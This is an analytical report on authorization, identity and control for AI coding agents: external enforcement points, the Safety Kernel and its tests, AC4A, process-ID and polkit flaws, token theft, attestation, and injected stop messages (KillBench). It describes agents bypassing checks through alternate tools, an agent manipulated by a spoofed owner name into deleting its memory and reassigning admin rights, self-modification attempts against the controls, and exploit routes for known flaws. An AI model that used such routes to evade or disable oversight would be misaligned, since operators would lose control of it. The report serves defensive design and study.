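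A model produces text, which can change the harness's memory only if the harness runs model-written code in its own process, loads a package the model chose, or has a fault that turns input into code. In the example, model-written code runs in a separate tool process under another account. Compromised software is the greater danger there, because a harness may load hundreds of packages and a single hostile one can change its memory.

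Incomplete coverage is a more ordinary problem. If the harness has 30 tools, its developers may have to add the check in 30 places and remember to add it again when they write the 31st. Dobrin and Chmiel cite a case from Galileo, a company that makes in-process controls, in which an agent avoided a check on one tool by taking the same action through another. A model can do this without any hostile aim, since trying another tool when the first one fails is usually sensible.

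### Separating the decision from its enforcement

Security engineers divide authorization into three parts. A policy administration point is where people write and change the rules. A policy decision point applies the rules to a request and returns an answer. A policy enforcement point holds the request until the answer arrives, then lets it through or blocks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to each tool call and treats the model's choice of a tool as a proposal, one of the inputs to the decision.

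Moving only the authorization decision out of the harness leaves enforcement inside it. Microsoft's Authorization Fabric, a design published on a Microsoft community blog, puts the decision point in a separate service, but the agent's software still has to call that service and apply its decision. The guidance tells builders to make the tools unreachable without that call, but Dobrin and Chmiel point out that nothing in the design enforces this.

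| Decision point | Enforcement point | What an attacker who controls the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the harness | In the harness | change the rules, skip the check or ignore the answer |
| Separate service | In the harness | skip the check or ignore the answer |
| Separate service | In front of the tool or resource | send requests, which the enforcement point can refuse |

Components that appear separate in an architecture diagram can still run in the same process. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose separate "planes" for governance and for running agents, but they allow a small installation to put both in a single process. Before relying on such a separation, an operator should check which process and account each component runs under.

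An external enforcement point can be a shared gateway or part of each service. Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the access-management company Gluu, objects to relying on a gateway because the services behind it then trust all the traffic they receive. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he wants a policy engine in every service, although this would produce many more decision logs for people to interpret. That could be burdensome across a whole company, but the stop, oversight and modification interfaces involve only a few services, such as the stop service and the promotion service, so each can reasonably check its own callers.

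### One request through the Safety Kernel

The Unfireable Safety Kernel is an open-source authorization service from ARYA Labs. Despite its name, it isn't part of the operating system's kernel. It is an ordinary process, written mainly in the programming language Rust, that decides whether an agent may take an action. Dobrin and Chmiel set four requirements for such a service:

- **Process separation:** The check runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
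- **Enforcement before the action, on the only path:** Every consequential action passes through the check before it takes effect, and the deployment provides no other route.
- **Failing closed at two levels:** An error, an unreadable response or an invalid signature leads to a refusal. If the check as a whole is unavailable, the agent does not start, or it stops taking consequential actions.
- **Signed evidence held outside:** Each allowed action adds an entry to a log that outsiders can verify, and the log's signatures include one from a key that the checking process doesn't have.

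Suppose the company puts the Safety Kernel in front of its deployment application, and the harness sends a request to install a new payments library on a test server. The request has to pass four enforcement points, any of which can refuse it. The first is in nginx, a web server that receives the request before the application does. It catches requests that would otherwise miss the application's own checks, perhaps because someone left a debugging port open. The second is the main enforcement point. It is middleware, code that runs before the application handles any protected request. The third is a hook where the application calls the deployment tool, in case a developer misconfigured an earlier step.

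The fourth is in the client library that the application uses to contact the Safety Kernel. After repeated failures, a circuit breaker in the library refuses requests locally instead of waiting for a service that may be down. The Safety Kernel compares the request with its policy and returns a signed token containing the decision, an expiry time and a random number that prevents reuse. If the decision is "allow" and the signature is valid, the deployment goes ahead and is logged.

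The hook, the client library and, normally, the middleware run inside the application, so an attacker who takes over the application can bypass all three. Protection then depends on nginx and on network rules that leave no other route to the test server. The project's build tools reject a deployment that lacks an enforcement point, and a background program later looks for allowed actions that did not pass through all four. The test server would be better protected if it verified the token itself and refused any request without one. Like a signed approval, the token would need to identify the exact action, in this case the library and the server.

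Some rules have to change while the system is running. A helper process called the policy sidecar accepts these changes only from callers with the "worker" role. In the developers' tests, a caller reaches the protected operations by presenting a valid worker API key, so anyone who copies that key can act as a worker. For some requests, an empty list of patterns means "allow everything", so a mistake that clears the list removes the restriction, contrary to the requirement to fail closed. The developers limit this risk by treating an empty list as a privileged change.

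Deployments and weight changes should fail closed when the Safety Kernel is unavailable, but stop requests should still go through, so the stop service should work without the Safety Kernel's permission. NVIDIA recommends that when a control is missing, the system enter a safer state that its operators approved in advance. For a coding agent, that usually means halting, but a machine that controls physical equipment may need to keep operating within tight limits.

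### How a transparency log exposes tampering

If the Safety Kernel itself were compromised, it could issue properly signed permission for every request, and all four enforcement points would let the requests through. A transparency log can expose such a compromise. The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps website owners discover certificates wrongly issued in their name.

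The log keeps its entries in a hash tree like the one that protects a checkpoint, except that it combines the hashes in pairs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the root. This takes about log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries. With one million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, so a checker doesn't have to download the whole log.

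A checker who kept yesterday's root can also ask for proof that today's log begins with the same entries. If someone has deleted or altered any of those entries, no valid proof exists. But somebody outside the company has to keep old roots and compare them with other people's. Otherwise, the log's operator could replace the whole log and show different versions to different checkers.

In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the Safety Kernel signs each log entry, and the operator adds a signature with a private key that the Safety Kernel never holds. An auditor can take a logged request and the policy, work out the correct decision, and compare it with the recorded one. This works only if the log preserves the full request and the policy version in force. Only the Safety Kernel's own key protects entries made since the operator last signed, so frequent signing matters.

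Such an audit finds a wrongly authorized deployment after it has happened. The design requires log entries only for allowed actions, but operators should also record refusals. A harness that suddenly makes 50 requests to change the monitor's settings deserves attention even if all of them are refused.

### What the proofs cover

The developers used two tools to prove that the Safety Kernel fails closed. The first, Z3, searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They used it to prove this statement about a simplified model of the system:

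(gate passes ∧ system set to fail closed) ⇒ (decision is "allow" ∧ no communication error)

If the system is set to fail closed and the gate lets a request through, then the decision was "allow" and it arrived without a communication error. Z3 searched for a counterexample and proved that none exists. The developers also confirmed that the model allows a system to be set to fail open, so the fail-closed condition excludes some possible states.

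The second tool, Kani, checks Rust code directly. The developers used it on the function that controls the circuit breaker. A breaker is "closed" in normal operation, like an electrical circuit that lets current flow.

| State of the breaker | When a request may go to the Safety Kernel |
|---|---|
| Closed: the service is responding | at any time |
| Open: the service has been failing | only after a waiting period |
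| Half-open: the client is testing whether the service has recovered | only if no other test request is in progress |

The function's two other true-or-false inputs record whether the waiting period is over and whether a test request is in progress, so there are only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible cases. Kani covers all of them, but so does an ordinary test in the project that tries them one at a time. The proof shows that this function handles every case correctly, and the running program uses the same function.

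This result is much narrower than a proof of the authorization system. The function determines whether the client may contact the Safety Kernel, not whether the agent may deploy a library. The proof also assumes that the function's inputs are correct, and Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they still need to check whether the breaker correctly detects the service's state under heavy load. They tested the code that signs and verifies tokens, builds the log's tree and evaluates the policy, but did not prove it correct. Neither proof can rule out another route to the test server on a particular company's network.

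### What the tests show

The developers tested the Safety Kernel with another ARYA system, a deterministic "world model" that proposes and applies changes to its own components. They copied the full production system and added an adversary to the copy, designed to escape its controls. Of 1,000 attempted self-modifications, the Safety Kernel refused all 704 aimed at the protected core, which included the policy and the Safety Kernel itself. It allowed the other 296, which were harmless changes to other parts.

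The developers then turned on the operator's kill switch, and the Safety Kernel refused another 300 modifications, 91 of them harmless. The switch stopped only changes that needed authorization, although the paper calls this an absolute halt. To stop work already under way, an operator would still need to kill the control group or, if a model is choosing the actions, withhold the model's output, as Control Room does.

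A separate campaign sent 6,240 authorization requests, 6,038 of them over the network to the compiled Safety Kernel. The rest tested the decision code on its own. The attacks included forged operator orders, reused permissions and attempts to disguise a protected component as an ordinary one, and none produced a wrongful authorization.

None of the 704 attempts on the core succeeded, but one program made all of them against the same few targets, so they are not independent random samples of the attacks the system will face. If they were, the result would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Repeating an attack against deterministic code adds little information, so the variety of the attacks matters more than their number. The developers chose the kinds of attack themselves, and they had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment.

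The test also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or write to the sidecar's environment. These assumptions are reasonable if the key is on separate hardware and the sidecar has its own account, but they fail if the agent has administrator rights on a machine that holds both the key and the sidecar.

The evidence from the 296 harmless changes also has a gap, because the developers did not confirm that authorized changes persisted. A convincing test of a gate would show that changes take effect when the gate allows them and don't when it refuses them. This test recorded the Safety Kernel's verdicts, which are good evidence about its decisions but weaker evidence that those decisions controlled what happened to the system. Outsiders can rerun the proofs and the smaller robustness tests from the public code, but the results with the self-modifying system come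 from ARYA's own records.

The project's history gives another reason for caution, because it shows that a system can pass a large set of tests and still behave unexpectedly in use. The developers first wrote the Safety Kernel in Python. Before switching to Rust, they compared the two versions on 1,000 generated requests and found identical output, apart from fields such as timestamps that they expected to differ. After the switch, a daily comparison with the running system found nine discrepancies that the sampled checks on code changes had missed.

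Delay is the main drawback of running an external check. With 20 requests in progress at once, the slowest 1% took at least 496.9 milliseconds in the Rust version and 920.0 milliseconds in the Python version. A separate production check required this 99th-percentile latency to be no more than 10 milliseconds, and the developers report that the Rust version passed. The paper doesn't explain the roughly fifty-fold difference between the Rust results, though the hardware and the load may have differed. A coding agent could tolerate either latency. At the higher one, about two calls in a 200-call task would wait half a second or more, which is short compared with the time the model spends generating its replies. A service that handles thousands of agents would need better measurements, because the Rust version slowed down in a brief test with 100 simultaneous requests.

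### Turning a call into a permission

A check that the agent can't bypass must still determine what a request will do. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) addresses this by setting permissions on resources instead of on tools. An application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months, which contain days. A permission allows an action on one part of the tree and everything below it, such as reading all of June 2026. The same permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar's programming interface or uses its web page.

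When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and runs a permission function supplied by the application, which lists the permissions that the call needs. A second function subtracts what the user has granted, and AC4A allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the deployment service uses this method and the company has granted the coding agent one permission, to deploy the payments program to the test environment. The model then proposes a call that would update the test and live environments together:

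needed: deploy to {test/payments, live/payments}
granted: deploy to {test/payments}
remaining: deploy to {live/payments}

AC4A refuses the call because one item remains after the subtraction. Permission to read the live environment would not help, since AC4A checks each action separately. The subtraction must never understate what remains, but it may overstate it and so block some legitimate work.

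AC4A enforces the wrong limit if the permission function is incorrect, for example if a calendar's function returns only January for a call that also reads part of February. The paper's sample calendar function could easily make such a mistake because it infers the action from words in the operation's name, such as "create" or "update", and treats everything else as reading. If a developer later added an operation called `delete_event`, the function would require only permission to read. It would be safer to list the operations explicitly and refuse any that are unlisted.

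AC4A is more permissive about unlisted parts of a web page, letting the agent see and use any element that the page's configuration file doesn't mention. This is practical because most of a page is headings and menus, but a redesign can expose a protected button until someone updates the file. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent given permission to change one calendar entry can later delete another entry on the same day. AC4A can also use a language model to create missing permissions automatically. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where an audit record is enough.

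AC4A assumes that its own software is trustworthy and that calls cannot bypass it, two conditions the Safety Kernel tries to ensure. The Safety Kernel in turn relies on a written policy that describes each action correctly, which AC4A helps with. Zhou and Zhang survey a wider range of designs and compare their assumptions. These designs include Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules, and AgentBound, which confines the processes that provide an agent's tools.

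| Design | What it controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Kernel | actions sent for authorization | no other route, a protected operator key and a correct policy |
| AC4A | the resources that a call uses | trusted interception, suitable permissions and accurate mappings |
| Progent | tool calls and their arguments | an accurate account of what each tool does, and control over rule changes |
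| AgentBound | tool processes and their access | complete coverage and a trusted intermediary |

Combining sound components can still lose a restriction. Suppose the company's policy permits deployments of the payments program to test servers, but the system turns this into a credential that says only "may deploy". The deployment service can verify the credential perfectly and still update the live servers. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

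α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and E gives every effect those controls allow. The function α translates the effects back into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In the example, the left side includes a deployment to a live server and the right side doesn't, so the condition fails. Operators can check it automatically only if the policy and the tools' effects have precise descriptions, the translation never leaves out a possible effect, and no action can avoid the controls.

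### The case for checks inside the agent

An external check can use only the information sent to it. Suppose a stranger comments on a public bug report, recommending a particular version of a library, and the model proposes installing that version on a test server. The deployment service receives a well-formed request from an authorized harness. The request doesn't show whether the version number came from the developer or the stranger, although the harness could have recorded its source.

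The best argument for checks inside the agent's process is that they can inspect every step, not only the requests that cross the agent's boundary. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, Galileo chose in-process checks over a gateway for this reason. Such a check can examine a plan before the agent acts on it, or text that one sub-agent passes to another within the same program. CaMeL, a research design, goes further and tracks which values came from untrusted data, so that a rule can prevent them from determining a sensitive tool call. Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorization decision should consider both who delegated the authority and where the information behind the request came from. The harness is often the only component that can identify that information's source.

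An in-process check can also help the agent recover from a refusal. HackerNoon's *Authorization Belongs Inside the OpenClaw Agent Loop (Not at the Edge)* demonstrates a version of OpenClaw that submits each proposed tool call to a separate policy service. A refusal includes a reason and sometimes a hint about what the policy would allow, so the model can change its plan or ask for approval. This saves work when the model makes a mistake. If the model is following an injected instruction, the same hint may help it find a harmful action that the policy permits. An external service can also give reasons, so this benefit does not require enforcement inside the agent.

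*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes an authorization gateway on a separate machine. It describes CaMeL, Progent and similar designs as complementary to the gateway, but points out that they enforce their rules in an environment that an attacker can influence through the model. The two kinds of check can work together if the external one uses information from the harness only to make its decisions stricter. NVIDIA recommends this kind of rule, under which risk signals may reduce an agent's access but never increase it.

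In the library example, the harness would label the version number as coming from an untrusted web page, and the deployment service would require a person's approval. A "trusted" label would give the harness no additional rights. A compromised harness could leave out the untrusted label and use its ordinary permission to deploy to test servers, but it couldn't reach the live ones. The company should therefore set the harness's permissions assuming that every label it sends may be false.

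## How a system identifies the caller, and how identification fails

Before the deployment service can apply its policy, it has to establish that a request came from the harness and not from the tool process, another agent or a stranger. The stop service likewise has to establish that a request came from an operator. Each request comes with some evidence of who sent it, such as a name, a number supplied by the kernel or a signed token, and these kinds of evidence prove very different things.

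### What each form of identity proves

| Form of identity | What the system checks | Who vouches for it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | the text matches a trusted name | nobody, since users choose their own | everything about the sender |
| Self-declared agent ID | the ID is on a list | the agent's own software | that this agent sent the request |
| Process ID | a process with this number is running | the kernel | that it is the same process as before |
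| User ID | the account the process runs under | the kernel | which of the account's programs is calling |
| Code signature | the program matches what its publisher signed | the holder of the signing key | which scripts, plug-ins or instructions the program is following |
| Bearer token | the issuer's signature and the expiry date | the service that issued the token | that the caller is the one who received it |
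| Attested workload | a signed record of the software a machine loaded | usually the hardware's maker | later changes in memory, and what a model will output |

Process IDs and user IDs come from the kernel, so a caller cannot simply make them up, but they don't identify the caller on another machine. If a sub-agent in the cloud calls the deployment service over the network, the service needs a token or other evidence of the caller's identity sent with the request.

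The forms lower in the table don't replace those above them. Attestation can show that a machine loaded the approved harness, but not which developer's task the harness is working on. Similarly, if the tool process runs a script with Python, the code signature on the Python program is valid whatever the script does, so a service that admits any caller with that signature admits every Python script on the machine. Even a correctly identified caller may be acting on someone else's instructions, which is a separate problem.

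### Names that anyone can copy

A display name is the weakest evidence in the table, and agents have handed over control because of one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents in a live laboratory environment. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already refused this researcher's requests, it detected that their permanent Discord user ID had not changed, and it refused again.

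The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. The agent accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description, changed its own name, and reassigned administrative access. The study's summary also lists a system shutdown among the requests the agent carried out, but the published screenshot shows the agent only starting to prepare one.

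Discord supplies the sender's user ID with every message, so the agent could have relied on it in both channels. But it had no lasting record of which ID belonged to its owner. The study suggests adding that ID to the agent's instructions, but says this would only partly solve the problem and would work only on Discord. The model would also still have to compare the IDs itself. In a safer design, the harness compares the IDs before the model sees the message, and requests to stop the agent or change its administrators go to a service that does its own check.

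Ordinary code can make the same mistake if it compares the wrong identifier. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets users list who may give it orders. According to IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), it recognised those people by display name instead of permanent ID, so an attacker only had to learn and adopt one trusted person's display name. The developers quickly fixed the flaw for Telegram, but it persisted for Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. If a single function had extracted the permanent ID from every platform's messages and refused any message without one, the developers could have fixed the flaw in one place.

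Agents also identify one another by labels. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a test of an orchestrator, a model that assigns work to sub-agents. In one condition, the orchestrator sees each sub-agent's provider, model name and version. In another, the researchers swap the labels of two sub-agents but leave the connections to them unchanged, so the orchestrator can choose a sub-agent by its label and reach a different model from the one named. An access rule should therefore depend on the connection, which the harness controls, rather than the label. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, visitors had few reliable ways to tell whether an account belonged to an agent, a person or an impersonator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*.

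Certificates make forgery much harder because a trusted authority signs a statement linking a name to a key, but attackers can sometimes fool the authority. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) mentions a flaw in an email verification process that attackers could use to obtain valid certificates for major websites' names. An impostor with such a certificate passes every check that relies on the authority. The payments company can reduce this risk for its own services by running a small internal authority and having the stop service accept only that authority's certificates.

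### Identities that go out of date

A caller's identity can change between the time the system checks it and the time the system acts on it. Suppose a service looks up process 4182 and finds that it is the monitor. If the monitor exits before the service grants the request, and a new tool process running model-written code receives the number 4182, the service gives the monitor's permission to that code.

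Linux reuses process IDs because the supply is limited. The kernel's traditional default limit is about 32,768, which a software build that starts 100 processes per second would use up in under six minutes. Many current distributions raise the limit to about 4.2 million, which would last the same build nearly 12 hours, but a long-running agent can easily reach that point.

Polkit, the service that decides who may shut down a Linux machine, can remember an administrator's approval for a short time so that the same process doesn't need approval again. It used to identify the process by its ID and start time. In October 2018, the security researcher Jann Horn reported that a delay in how Linux creates processes allowed a later process to match an earlier one on both values and take over its approval. The code comments in CentOS's *polkit 0.112 CVE 2019 6133.patch* include his report and describe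 the old way of identifying a process as "now known broken". The fix also compares user IDs, which prevents one user from taking over another's approval but doesn't protect a harness and a tool process that share an account from each other.

Linux has since gained a more reliable reference, the process file descriptor or pidfd, which never refers to a later process with the same number. If the stop service sends a signal through a pidfd after the process has ended, the call returns an error and no other process receives the signal. Corbet (2019), in *Rethinking race-free process signaling*, describes process ID reuse as the fundamental problem that pidfds address. According to a reader's comment under *Race-free process creation in the GNU C Library* (2023), a service that receives a process ID from another program has to verify that the number still belongs to the original process. The comment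 adds that the problem has caused several published vulnerabilities and that comparing start times is an unreliable workaround.

User IDs can also go out of date. Programs on the same Linux machine often communicate through a local socket, a connection that the kernel manages, and a service can get the caller's user ID and process ID from the kernel. According to the manual text quoted in pkg.go.dev's *peercred* (2025), these describe the caller at the time it connected. The manual page *getpeereid(3) get the effective credentials of a UNIX-domain peer* describes a similar call as reliable because neither side can influence the result. But the documentation of a socket library on Docs.rs warns that the user ID can mislead, since the process may have changed its privileges or passed the open connection to another process, and it calls the process ID "almost impossible to use correctly".

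The kernel reliably records which process opened a connection, but a different process may be using it now. For example, a harness could connect to the deployment service and then start a tool process that inherits the connection. The tool's requests would arrive under the harness's user ID, even though the tool runs under a different account. To prevent this, the harness should mark its connections to close when it starts another program, and the service should require a new connection for serious requests.

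A process ID is also too short-lived to identify an agent. Sharma and Shah point out that a process may restart or move to another machine while its agent continues. An operator who wants to stop "the payments agent" needs a current list of that agent's processes. The agent's own software is a poor source for this list because it may be faulty or hostile. The service manager that starts the processes can keep the list instead, or put the processes in a control group named after the agent.

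### An error that became an administrator

In 2021, another flaw in polkit, CVE-2021-3560, gave ordinary users the powers of root, the administrator's account, without any forgery. *CVE-2021-3560 polkit* (Buissart, 2021) explains that when a program requests a privileged action, polkit asks the system's message service which account the program belongs to, identifying the program by an unforgeable connection name that the service assigns. If the program disconnects just before polkit asks, the name is no longer valid and the service returns an error.

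The function that made the enquiry recorded this error but still reported success. It also returned a user ID that it had set to 0 before the enquiry and never updated, and on Linux, user ID 0 is root. Most of the code that used the function checked for a recorded error first, but one route through polkit did not. On that route, polkit treated the unidentified caller as root and allowed its request.

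GitHub's *Privilege escalation with polkit* (2021), written by the researcher who found the flaw, describes it as seven years old and easy to exploit with standard tools. Polkit's developers released a fix on 3 June 2021. Until then, any program on an affected system could gain full administrator rights, so a background service could power off the machine without the administrator approval it was supposed to need.

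Failing closed would have prevented this, but developers have to apply that rule to the identity lookup as well as to the final decision. The lookup should start from a value that has no rights, so that a forgotten check leads to a refusal. Better still, the lookup can return either an identity or an error, never both, which many modern programming languages can enforce. Developers should also test what happens when a caller disconnects halfway through a request, which ordinary tests rarely cover because legitimate programs usually wait for an answer.

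### Shared accounts and copied tokens

If the harness and the tool process run under one account, the kernel correctly reports the same user ID for both. The deployment service then has to give the model-written code in the tool process every right it gives the harness. The service's log can't show which of the two made a request, so investigators can't use it to trace a bad deployment. An operator who suspends the account stops both.

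Besides sharing accounts, agents can share a process with the software that governs them. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which adds policies, approvals and audit records to agents. The toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agents it governs, and its documentation describes it as application-level governance, not operating-system isolation. From outside that process, nobody can distinguish a request that the policy engine approved from one that an agent's code sent directly.

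Separate accounts are an easy remedy on one machine. Sub-agents in the cloud can instead each have a separate credential, so that an operator can revoke one without stopping the others. The credential is often a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Programs can easily pass such a token to one another, but anyone who steals it can use it too.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot from Salesloft, to copy customer data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce's systems accepted them. Revoking all of Drift's tokens ended the access but also cut off the legitimate chatbot. Similarly, if knowing a job identifier like those in Control Room were enough to use it, a stopped job could continue under the identifier of one that was still running. The engine should accept an identifier only with a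 credential that belongs to that job.

One defence is to bind the token to a key. The issuer writes the caller's public key into the token, and the caller must sign each request with the matching private key. A thief who finds the token in a log file or a chat message can't use it, because the private key is never sent. The defence is weaker against someone who controls the caller's machine, since the intruder can sign requests there without copying the key. Storing the key in separate hardware doesn't prevent this, but the intruder loses access when the company regains control of the machine.

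### Identity inside a single process

The kernel can identify which process made a request, but not which part of the process's code made it. The programming language Java once identified the code responsible using a method called stack inspection. Web browsers used to download small Java programs from websites and run them in the same process as trusted Java libraries. The Java runtime, which executes Java code, labelled each piece of code with its origin and gave each origin a set of permissions.

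When one function calls another, the runtime records the call on a stack, so the stack shows which function called which. Suppose a downloaded program asked a trusted library to delete a file. Java checked every function on the stack before allowing the deletion, and refused because the library had permission to delete files but the downloaded program did not. The program couldn't use the library's permission because its own call was still on the stack.

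Sometimes a library had to do something its caller was not allowed to do, such as reading a font file to display text. The library could mark that operation as privileged, and the inspection then stopped at the library and did not check its callers. A library that used this marker carelessly became a confused deputy, and such mistakes caused some of Java's many security flaws.

Stack inspection depended on protections in Java's runtime and checks in its libraries. The runtime prevented programs from writing to arbitrary memory, so they could not edit the stack or the list of permissions. It also loaded all the code itself, so it could label each piece correctly. Code in languages without these protections needed special permission to load. The developers of Java's libraries had to put a check before every sensitive operation. Java's maintainers marked the system for removal in 2021 and permanently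 disabled it in 2025, long after browsers had stopped running Java programs.

A typical harness meets few of these conditions. Many harnesses are written in Python, which does not attach a protected label to code showing where it came from. If a harness runs model-written Python in its own process, that code can read any tokens the harness holds and replace the harness's functions, including the one that checks permissions and any stack inspection written in Python.

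Even a perfect version of Java's stack inspection would not identify the model as the caller, because stack inspection follows only function calls and the model's output reaches the harness as data. When the harness acts on a tool call, every function on the stack belongs to the harness, just as when its own time limit expires. Stack inspection had the same limitation in Java, where a function that had returned was no longer on the stack, even if its result determined what the program did next. To follow the model's influence, a system has to track where each value came from, as CaMeL does.

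Model-written code is easier to handle, because the harness can run it in a separate process under a separate account. If that is too slow, the harness can use WebAssembly, a format for programs that can reach only their own section of memory and the functions that the harness gives them. The harness can then treat any call to those functions as coming from model-written code. A flaw in the WebAssembly runtime could defeat this protection, because the runtime shares a process with the harness.

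### From a table of IDs to cryptographic identity

Early designs for agent systems paid little attention to whether an agent's ID was genuine. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an operating system for agents in which a layer of ordinary software, the "AIOS kernel", shares models, memory and tools among them. Its access manager keeps a table that links each agent's ID to a privilege group. If agent A asks to read agent B's history, the manager looks up A's ID and allows the request only if A is in B's privilege group.

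The description of the access manager covers this lookup, but not how the manager verifies that a request carrying A's ID came from A. If agents can write the ID themselves, any agent can use A's permissions. The gap reflects Mei and colleagues' main goal at the time, which was to run many agents efficiently on limited hardware. Their experiments measured speed, waiting times and scores on standard tasks.

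In AgentKernel, published in September 2026, Zou and colleagues argue that impersonation is possible because most agents store their own credentials, so anyone who compromises an agent also gets its identity. In their design, a trusted local service generates a pair of keys for each agent and never releases the private one. It prepares an identity card that links the public key to the agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. A central registry signs the card and can revoke it. To prove its identity, the agent asks the local service to sign on its behalf.

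The card also sets the most that the agent may ever do. When agents A and B work together, the local service checks both cards and issues a temporary token whose permissions satisfy

S(session) ⊆ S(A) ∩ S(B)

where S(A) and S(B) are the two agents' limits. If A may read source code and deploy to test servers, and B may read source code and send email, their joint session can at most read source code. This prevents either agent from gaining rights through the other, but it also rules out some useful cooperation, such as having B email a report on A's deployment within the session.

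An agent that creates a sub-agent can pass on only some of its own permissions, and the sub-agent's card expires no later than its parent's. Revoking the parent's card also cancels the cards of all its descendants, so an operator could withdraw the identity of the harness and its four sub-agents with one order, without knowing where they run. However, each service they use has to check for revocation, and the agents can keep using a service until it does.

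Keeping the private key away from the agent prevents theft but not misuse. A harness that follows an injected instruction can still get a signature from the local service, and the signed request will be genuine in every respect that the card covers. AgentKernel also gives messages from agents with valid cards a higher initial level of trust than messages from unknown sources. That seems risky, because a valid card is good evidence of who sent a message but poor evidence that the message is safe. A verified agent may be repeating text from a web page it has just read.

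The central registry would also be an obvious target, since someone who could make it sign false cards could impersonate any agent. Zou and colleagues list an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems as their contributions, but no measurements of how well the design resists attack. Standards may take some time to settle these questions. *Agents of Chaos* notes that NIST, the US standards agency, named agent identity as one of its priorities in February 2026.

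### What attestation can show

AgentKernel can keep its keys in a trusted execution environment, the hardware-isolated memory that also protects model weights. Such hardware can usually provide attestation, which is signed evidence of the code a machine loaded. This evidence is useful because a key identifies the caller but doesn't show what software is using the key.

Attestation begins when the machine starts. Before each program runs, the one before it computes the program's hash and sends it to a protected chip or part of the processor, which keeps a running value r. If the programs are c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, the hardware updates the value with

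rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁, H(cᵢ))

where H is the hash function. Software can add to this chain but cannot set r directly, so a program that loads later cannot erase the evidence of an earlier one. Loading the same programs in a different order also gives a different result.

To check the harness's machine, the deployment service sends it a random number. The machine's hardware signs that number together with its measurement of the machine's software and the harness's public key. The deployment service verifies the signature using a certificate from the hardware's maker and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier answer, and the public key ensures that the caller on the connection is the software that the hardware measured. If the signature didn't cover the key, a compromised machine could forward the random number to an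 intact machine and present that machine's answer as its own.

Operators can also use attestation to restrict a model's weights to engines that check for stop orders. They can encrypt the weights and have a key service release the decryption key only to machines whose attestation shows they are running an approved engine.

The evidence describes what the machine loaded at a particular time. If the engine later accepts new weights over the network, or an attacker exploits a flaw to change its memory, the recorded value stays the same unless the software reports the change. Each update to the engine also produces a new value, so someone has to keep the list of approved values current. A company that is slow to remove old values will continue to accept versions with known flaws.

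For agents, the more important limit is that attestation identifies code and weights but cannot predict what a model will output. An agent that installs the wrong library because of a stranger's comment on a bug report has the same attestation as one that follows the developer's instructions. Knowing the program tells a reviewer a good deal about what most software can do, but much of a language model's behaviour depends on the text it is given, which a start-up measurement cannot include.

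### A stop order without a sender

All these methods attach some evidence of identity to a request. An order written into the text that a model reads has no such evidence, because the model receives its instructions, the user's messages and the contents of web pages as one sequence of text. Any name or official wording in a web page is part of that text and doesn't show who wrote it.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether such text could nevertheless stop a harmful agent. Their benchmark, KillBench, covers the case in which a website's owner wants to halt a web-browsing agent but has no access to its model or harness. They gave agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data or looking for weaknesses in a website. They placed a stop message in the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped at once,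 stopped later or finished the task. They compared four kinds of message on five models, one of which had had its safety training removed.

The best message, found by an automated search, stopped 98% of the runs that reached it in its highest result, which was for one model in one configuration. It averaged 47% over all the combinations, and a direct command to stop averaged 46%. The best message's success rate fell to about 16% among agents instructed in advance to ignore stop messages. Each combination had only one run through the tasks, so small differences mean little. The figures also apply only if the agent reads the message, which a real agent might never do.

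The researchers then added the same messages to 250 harmless tasks and tested only GPT-5.2 on them. The table compares these results with the same model's results on the harmful requests.

| Message in the web page | Harmful runs that stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Text optimised on another model | 6.1% | 48.4% |
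| Text from the automated search | 50.0% | 22.0% |

The direct command stopped about half of the harmful runs and almost all the legitimate work. Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the messages is selective enough to use as a kill switch. Outsiders could also easily use these messages to sabotage legitimate work. The researchers point out that anyone who controls what an agent reads can deploy one, which includes the website's owner and, on many sites, anyone who can post a comment.

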